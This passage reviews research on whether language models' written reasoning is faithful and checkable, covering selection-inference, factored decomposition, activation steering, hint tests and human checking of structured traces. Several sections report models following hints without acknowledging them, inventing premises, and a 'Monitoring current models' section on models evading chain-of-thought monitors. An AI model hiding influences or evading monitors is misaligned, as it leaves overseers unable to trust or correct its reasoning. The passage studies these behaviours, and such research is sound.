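In the experiments without a tool, the model can see the original problem when it answers, so it can get the answer either from the trace or directly from the program. No format, however strict, prevents it from bypassing the trace. Selection-inference prevents this for each inference by withholding the question and the rest of the context. If an experimenter changed "Nice people are kind" to "Nice people are quiet" in the second selection of the Fiona problem, the inference call would probably conclude that Fiona is quiet. An outside tool or a logic solver has the same advantage, since it receives only what the model passes to it.

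Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested how much this separation adds to a structured format. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought with two ways of breaking a question into sub-questions. In one, the model writes and answers all the sub-questions in a single context. The other, called factored decomposition, works as follows:

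1. **Decompose.** The model receives the question and writes a list of sub-questions. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed.
2. **Answer separately.** Each sub-question goes to the model in a fresh context, without the original question or the other sub-questions. The answers are 1996 and 2004.
3. **Update.** The model inserts these answers into any sub-questions that depend on them, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
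4. **Recombine.** The model receives the original question again, along with all the sub-questions and answers, and gives its final answer.

The experiment used 1,200 questions and one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested for hidden influences by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they examined, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence missing from the stated reasoning.

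| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short, out of 100 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The sub-question format accounts for most of the increase in how often mistakes in the reasoning changed the answer. The other improvements came from separating the contexts. Without separation, the format hardly affected the results of the test that cut the reasoning short, and it made the model more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion. This supports the idea behind selection-inference that hiding information from a step protects better than asking for the step in a particular form.

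Separation did not give complete protection. The calls that write the sub-questions and the final answer both receive the original question, so a suggestion in it can still influence either call. In another test, where the correct answer to every worked example was option A, the three methods were about equally resistant to that pattern.

Using separate contexts improved faithfulness but also reduced accuracy. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model was right 79.7% of the time, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the gain from chain-of-thought. Accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense in isolation. In a summary of the research, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers say they have very low confidence that this loss of accuracy would apply generally.

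Factored decomposition also does not ensure context faithfulness. The sub-question about The Shins comes with no text to consult, so the model answers from memory. If it misremembered the year, the final answer could depend entirely on the written steps and still be wrong. Selection-inference addresses both kinds of faithfulness by combining separate calls with a supplied context. However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that its original paper did not explicitly measure whether its explanations were faithful to the process.

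### Answers settled in advance

Intervention tests change the text without examining the model's internals. Cox and colleagues examined the internals of five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, for evidence that the answer was already fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. They used four yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

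w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

On new questions, they predicted the answer from how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC exceeded 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social judgements, and ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy the most on average, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

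An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it, because an easy question may lead to the same answer by any route. Cox and colleagues therefore altered the activations as the model wrote, replacing each list of activations x with x + αw, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally large change in a random direction did.

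The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. One question was whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. Without intervention, the model said no, because he is a footballer. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the premises remained true but the conclusion did not follow from them. In a sample of 200 chains with reversed answers, an AI judge found only false premises in 47, only an invalid conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. So a model can invent a premise to justify an answer that something else has determined.

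An important limitation of the experiment is that the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push before the answer begins, but leave this to future work.

The evidence was also much weaker for a model trained to reason at length. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the early activations predicted the answer well only on anachronisms, and pushing them had a negligible effect on all four tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that the answers of such models depend more on their written reasoning. This is plausible, but they tested only one such model.

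### Influences that the trace omits

A test can also change the prompt instead of the reasoning. In a hint test, the experimenter adds a clue that points to a wrong answer, then checks whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the clue. The hint test measures completeness, one of Barez and colleagues' four requirements, whereas changing the written steps tests whether the answer depends on them.

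Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Cox and colleagues, the models revealed their use of the hints in less than 20% of samples.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this kind of result does not prove a chain unfaithful, and reports that some chains that omit the hint still count as faithful by other measures, including the filler test. The two results are compatible because the written steps may contribute to the answer even when the chain leaves out something else that also contributed. Such a chain is therefore acceptable to a reader who wants to know whether the steps mattered, but not as a complete account of what mattered.

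Leaving a hint out of the stated reasoning should be harder when the model needs to write out steps to use it. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the tests to eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a calculation that the model had to carry out to find the wrong answer.

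All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, often without acknowledging them. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of following them without acknowledgment, 38 percentage points above the rate at which it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. With complex hints, this gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always acknowledged them.

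These results suggest that written reasoning reveals more when a model cannot do the work silently, but models differ in what they can do silently. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well models decoded hints with and without written reasoning. For hints based on multiplying long numbers, most models needed to write out their reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that some models declined complex hints because they were less willing to use them once they had to reason openly.

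Models often mentioned hints even when they could have decoded them without writing out the steps. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop mentioning hints if developers trained them against a monitor that penalized what they wrote.

### Long reasoning before a tidy trace

Many current models write a separate "thinking" section before answering. The answer may contain its own short explanation, which can omit things the thinking mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which twelve open models had followed misleading hints. In more than half of them, a reader who saw only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. In 11.8%, neither the thinking nor the answer acknowledged it.

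The share of cases in which only the thinking acknowledged the hint varied widely, with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. In a related comparison, *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking sections and in none of its answers. *Lie to Me* describes this as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that models learn to give short answers, which leave out the hint along with other details.

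The same gap could arise in selection-inference if a reasoning model made the selections. The selection call includes both the question and the whole context, so the model could solve the Fiona problem in its thinking and then pick the premises for a neat proof. The proof might be valid, and changing a selection would still change the inference drawn from it. The system would therefore pass an intervention test on the calls, even though the trace would not show how the model found the answer. The inference call leaves less room for this because it does not include the question.

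If the model's thinking is available, researchers can apply the tests to it as well as to the tidy trace. Editing only the tidy trace may reveal little if the thinking remains in the context, because the model can then take the answer from the thinking.

### Monitoring current models

Developers use written reasoning to look for misconduct as well as mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than process faithfulness, because a chain can reveal an intention to cheat without fully explaining how the model reached its answer.

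OpenAI's leading model has become less transparent by this standard. In its September 2026 safety overview, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, gives figures for one likely contributor, the model's ability to alter its reasoning on request. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking managed it in only 1.7% of cases. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to tools and no written reasoning, so an intervention test would have no steps to edit.

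OpenAI qualifies these findings in the safety overview. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit Dhoot and colleagues' results. But Dhoot and colleagues tested only two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the open gpt-oss-120b, so their findings may not carry over to Astra, which has much more control over what it writes.

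The decline may be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version of the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Future models might also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), safety researchers were concerned about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which can repeat internal computation before producing the next token. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

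## Is a trace that names its premises easier to check?

A reader may miss a mistake even when a model writes out all its reasoning. A trace's checkability is how accurately and quickly a person or another model can find its faulty step. Researchers measure it using traces whose faults they already know, and record how many faulty traces a checker catches, how many sound ones it accepts, how often it identifies the faulty step, and how long it takes. They need both of the first two measures because a checker that approves everything accepts every sound trace but catches no faulty ones, and still scores 50% overall if half the traces are faulty.

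A trace can be easy to check without being faithful to the process. If a model copies the answer to the Fiona problem from a stray note and then writes the valid proof, a reader can quickly confirm every step, but not that the steps produced the answer. A trace may also accurately record how a model reached its answer, but contain so many pages of false starts and corrections that a reader misses a mistake.

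### Numbered premises

In 2023, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 whole chains of thought and asked whether they were correct. The model approved 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant statements were distracting it. They designed a format called Natural Program, which works in three stages:

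1. **List.** The model writes down the statements in the question and numbers them.
2. **Cite.** It numbers each reasoning step too, and gives the numbers of the statements that the step uses.
3. **Check.** For each step, a new call to the model receives only the step and the statements it cites, and judges whether the step follows.

The Fiona problem would look like this:

| Number | Cites | Statement |
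|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Red people are nice |
| 2 | – | Nice people are kind |
| 3 | – | Kind and red people are white |
| 4 | – | Fiona is red |
| 5 | – | Question: is it true that Fiona is not white? |
| 6 | 1, 4 | Fiona is nice |
| 7 | 2, 6 | Fiona is kind |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7 (answering 5) | Fiona is white, so the answer is no |

Suppose the model skips a step and concludes "Fiona is white" from statement 6 alone. A checker with the whole list could derive the conclusion itself and approve the step. A checker that receives only "Fiona is nice" cannot derive it, so it is more likely to object.

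The format is looser than selection-inference in two ways. First, a step can use common knowledge without citing it, such as the fact that November has 30 days, so the checker has to decide what qualifies. Second, the model writes the numbered premises itself, whereas in selection-inference a program copies them. The procedure checks the steps but not this list. If the model invented the premise "Nice people are white" and listed it as a statement from the question, later steps could cite it and pass.

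Ling and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of problem, with 50 sound and 50 faulty chains for each. People decided which chains were sound.

| What GPT-3.5 received | Sound chains accepted | Faulty chains caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step at a time, with every earlier statement | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step at a time, with only the cited statements | 85% | 54% | 69% |

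The last two rows isolate the effect of hiding irrelevant statements. Hiding them improved the average by 12 points, mostly because the model rejected fewer sound chains. More than half of that reduction came from a single task, questions about dates. Without a worked example in the prompt of how to check a step, the average fell from 69% to 53%, even when the model saw only the cited statements.

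Performance varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, the model accepted 84% of the sound chains and caught 84% of the faulty ones. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, it caught only 6% of the faulty chains. Ling and colleagues suggest that this task is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so few of them can be left out when checking a step.

These results come from a 2023 model, and newer models may need less help. In Pham and colleagues' tests on GRACE, judging one step at a time did not reliably help.

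### Better checking without better answers

Ling and colleagues also used the checker to choose answers. The model wrote ten chains for each problem, the checker discarded any chain with a step that failed, and the most common answer among the remaining chains was selected. This was slightly less accurate than a simple vote among all ten chains in the same format.

The checker discarded chains that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about April. That statement does not contain the figure 0.81, so the step does not follow from it. Rejecting the step was correct, although a reader would probably call this a clerical error. Discarding the chain removes a correct vote, which is a loss for a user who only wants the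 answer. It still helps a user who wants a valid argument, but answer accuracy does not measure that benefit.

Citing premises also doesn't protect against misunderstanding the question. In another problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added them to the 17. The checker missed this mistake. The conversion is correct if "pennies" means an amount of money, and only the wording of the question makes clear that the word means coins.

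### Adding links to an ordinary chain

Natural Program requires the model to cite its premises as it reasons. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an ordinary chain and has a model find each step's premises afterwards. The result, a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC), is a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on.

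The premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ are a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions. F(s | P) is 1 if a checker can verify the step s from the premises P, and 0 otherwise.

- **Verifiability:** F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1. The premises are enough to check the step.
- **Minimality:** F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ. Without any one of them, the step can no longer be verified.

The procedure then looks for three kinds of error. A model first checks each step's arithmetic in isolation, then checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps to find accumulation errors, which are steps that passed both checks but depend on an incorrect step. An accumulation error also counts as incorrect, so the label spreads to every step that depends on it.

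For example, suppose that a school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and 3 boxes of 10 pens. It keeps as many pencils as it has pens, and shares the remaining pencils equally between two teachers. How many does each teacher get? A model writes four steps:

| Step | Premises | Checked by itself | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 4 × 12 = 46 pencils | Question only | Wrong, because 4 × 12 = 48 | Mathematical error |
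| 2. There are 3 × 10 = 30 pens | Question only | Correct | Correct |
| 3. There are 46 − 30 = 16 pencils to share | Steps 1 and 2 | Correct | Accumulation error |
| 4. Each teacher gets 16 / 2 = 8 pencils | Step 3 | Correct | Accumulation error |

Steps 1 and 2 meet both conditions as premises of step 3 because they supply the numbers 46 and 30, and removing either step would leave one number without a source. Step 4 needs only step 3, so adding step 1 to its premises would violate minimality.

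The links show that the mistake in step 1 affects steps 3 and 4 but not step 2. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that earlier work usually discarded everything after the first mistake, which would include step 2. To repair this chain, a person or program needs to correct step 1 and recalculate steps 3 and 4, which gives the right answer of nine pencils.

### What a missing link does

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well models found the premises on four sets of math problems. The most important measure is recall, the share of true premises that a model finds. Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98%, and GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B found about 89% to 95%. Smaller models did worse; Qwen 2.5 7B found 60% to 73%.

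In the pencil problem, suppose a model misses the link from step 3 to step 1. The checker then receives step 3 with no source for the number 46. It may reject the step as unsupported, which is a false alarm about the logic. Or it may approve the subtraction. The program then finds that step 3 is linked only to step 2, which is correct, so it labels steps 3 and 4 correct too. The report still shows the mistake in step 1, but the mistake appears not to have affected the answer.

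If a model finds each link in a ten-link chain with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so even 90% recall leaves gaps in most chains of that length. At 97% recall, it would find all ten 74% of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues say that an extra premise does no harm to the check. This is true when checking a step's logic, but an extra link can make the program report an accumulation error where there is none. For example, if a model wrongly linked step 2 to step 1, the program would label the correct count of pens an accumulation error. Extra links are more common than missing ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, 19% to 30% of the links were wrong, depending on the problems.

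Asking GPT-4o about every pair of steps separately raised its recall on correct GSM8K solutions from 94% to 99%, but lowered the share of its links that were right from 89% to 75%. The model often linked a step to earlier steps it relied on only indirectly, as well as to its direct premises.

Imperfect premise links had little effect on the overall results. When Mukherjee and colleagues supplied the reference premises instead of the models' own, the accuracy of three large models changed by less than 4 percentage points, and sometimes fell slightly.

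### How much the links help models

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their procedure with a single call used to classify each step given the whole chain up to that point. They report that using the premises improved accuracy by 6 to 16 points, but their full results range from a loss of 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a gain of 17 for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K.

The averages hide an exchange between two kinds of mistake. This table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions that had ended in a wrong answer:

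| Model and method | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Detection improves most for accumulation errors. This makes sense because a program finds them by following links, while the baseline model has to keep track of which earlier steps were wrong and work out what depends on them. But false alarms on correct steps also increase, especially for Llama.

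The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hiding irrelevant steps. The new procedure also splits one question with four possible labels into separate questions about arithmetic and logic, which might help even if the checker saw the whole chain. Ling and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on this point because it changed only the statements the checker received.

The reference labels are imperfect too. OpenAI's o1-preview produced them, and when two of the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with the error labels in five and the premise labels in four. Models also did better on mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted than on natural mistakes. When given the premises, for example, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 86% of the steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted mistakes, compared with 75% in those with natural ones. Tests that rely on inserted mistakes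 may therefore make checking look easier than it is.

Selection-inference has an advantage over both methods because its program records the exact premises given to each inference call. The links therefore don't depend on a model's guesses or on citations it could get wrong. A checker can test each inference against its selected premises, as the verifier in NLProofS does with its conclusions and premises, and a program can use the record to find accumulation errors. The record can still include a superfluous premise, which might make a correct step look like an accumulation error.

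### Studies of human checkers

Few controlled studies have tested whether people check structured traces better than plain ones, and none of them used traces from selection-inference. Creswell and colleagues read their system's traces to judge their quality, not to find out whether the format made mistakes easier to spot.

The most relevant experiment is by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose answering times suggested guessing or distraction. Each student checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems in one of four formats:

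- **Plain text** presented the reasoning as ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text** showed one step at a time, with colours for important numbers and a summary of the problem alongside.
- **Pseudo-code** turned each step into a line like one in a computer program, with a panel that tracked the variables.
- **A graph** showed the numbers as nodes, with lines connecting each result to the values that produced it.

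The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy by statistically significant margins. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in time when they compared the formats in pairs.

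The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were faulty. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The improvement might therefore reflect greater suspicion as well as better judgment. Identifying the faulty step is a better measure, since suspicion alone doesn't reveal where the mistake is. But the mistakes had been inserted deliberately, and natural ones may be harder for people to find, as they are for models.

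The experiment also provides little evidence that the links themselves helped. The graph, the format that comes closest to naming each step's premises, raised the share of faulty steps identified by 19 percentage points over plain text. Interactive text, with colours, a summary and buttons, raised it by 13. Verdicts did not differ significantly between the three interactive formats. The published statistics also need correcting, because the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, appears for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely for three such different measurements.

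*HoT* (2025) tested highlighted chain of thought, in which the model tags facts from the question and marks where its answer uses them. Readers see these tags as highlights. The experimenters took 120 such answers, half of them wrong, and removed the tags to make plain versions with the same words. People checked the highlighted versions faster, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was correct.

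The effect of that bias on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on the original datasets. This is plausible if most answers there are correct, because a reader who accepts answers too readily will then usually be right. However, that reader would often miss the wrong answers.

Links to evidence may also save readers from searching for it. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that connects web-browsing agents' answers to views of the pages behind them. In 23 of the 46 trials where people using it answered correctly, they finished checking without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 for an ordinary interface. They were checking facts from websites, not chains of reasoning, but selection-inference could offer the same benefit because its traces quote the relevant parts of the context.

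### Diagnosing long traces

Many current models produce reasoning much longer than the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built an interface called ReasonDiag for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. It finds the premises of each step by the same method as PARC, checks factual claims against web searches, and uses a formal solver to test whether conclusions follow.

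An overview shows the steps along a line, with red arcs from each error to the later steps it affects. Below it, a second diagram groups the steps into sections and links premises to conclusions. Clicking an error shows the evidence against it, and the original text remains available alongside.

One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, used the interface on a 97-step calculation. She filtered the steps to find the final answer, which the interface marked as depending on an error. She followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model should have borrowed from the thousands column but had not reduced that digit. Another participant traced an answer about baseball statistics to a figure that the model had introduced with "I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact, with no new evidence.

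Sixteen people, aged 18 to 31, tried the interface on two traces and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were 6.25 for locating faulty steps, 6.00 for judging correctness, 5.81 for the display of premises and conclusions, and 5.44 for the display of how errors spread. One participant said that when a step had many links, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

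Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people find errors better than reading plain text does, but their study did not test this. It had no group that read plain text, and it reported participants' opinions instead of how often or how quickly they found the right step. People who have just been guided through a new tool may also rate it generously.

The automatic detector did less well when Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, compared with 43% for GPT-5. About 44% of its false alarms came from errors spreading through the links. Links help trace a model's mistakes, but if the detector wrongly rejects an early step, it may also flag everything that depends on that step.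 The links also make these false alarms easier to clear, since a reader who finds that the early step is correct can dismiss the rest together.

### The price of checking

Checking each step separately needs many more calls to a model. Ling and colleagues' default settings use ten chains and three votes on each step. For chains of five steps, this means ten calls to write the chains and 150 (10 × 5 × 3) to check them. Extra votes help little when the model makes the same mistake each time. On simple addition and subtraction problems, going from one vote to ten raised the share of sound chains accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of faulty chains caught rose only from 38% to 40%.

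PARC needs fewer calls, roughly three for each step: one to find the premises, one to check the arithmetic and one to check the logic. A ten-step chain therefore needs about 30. Asking about every pair of steps would take 45 calls just to find the links. Selection-inference needs no extra calls to find links, but producing its record already required scoring many candidate statements at each step.

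Traces that name their premises also take longer to read. A full selection-inference trace for the Fiona problem contains ten statements (seven premises and three conclusions), whereas a plain chain could give only the three conclusions. Citing premises by number shortens the trace, but the reader then has to look up each statement, which is easy with eight statements and tedious with a hundred.

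### Trust in orderly traces

A trace can also persuade people instead of helping them check. In a study of fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged 74% of claims correctly with an explanation from ChatGPT and 59% without help. They did about as well with retrieved passages, at 73%, but took longer. The explanations did not help when they were, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "convincingly wrong".

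Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who knew some science but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Five groups of 25 people judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

| What people received with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
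|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers as often with a trace as with no explanation, though the trace helped them recognize correct ones. The table therefore does not support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The study concludes the same about one-sided arguments, which did raise the acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points. Each group made around 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be chance, and so could the seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides.

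Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so it could not have been a record of R1's reasoning. An explanation can seem to reveal a process that its writer had no access to, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

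People are also much better at noticing some faults than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about a moral situation shown in an image and a short text. The experimenters left some chains intact and introduced one of three faults into each of the others. People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact chains, so some of the correct reports on the altered chains were probably guesses. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but barely changed how much they said they trusted the system.

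Selection-inference is designed to prevent invented premises, which people are relatively good at noticing. The errors that remain often involve something missing, such as a rule's second condition or a fact that would overturn the conclusion. Listing the premises should help readers notice a missing condition, since they can compare the rule with the facts beside it. But they can't learn from the list that a contrary fact was left out, such as that Fiona's neighbours find her rude.
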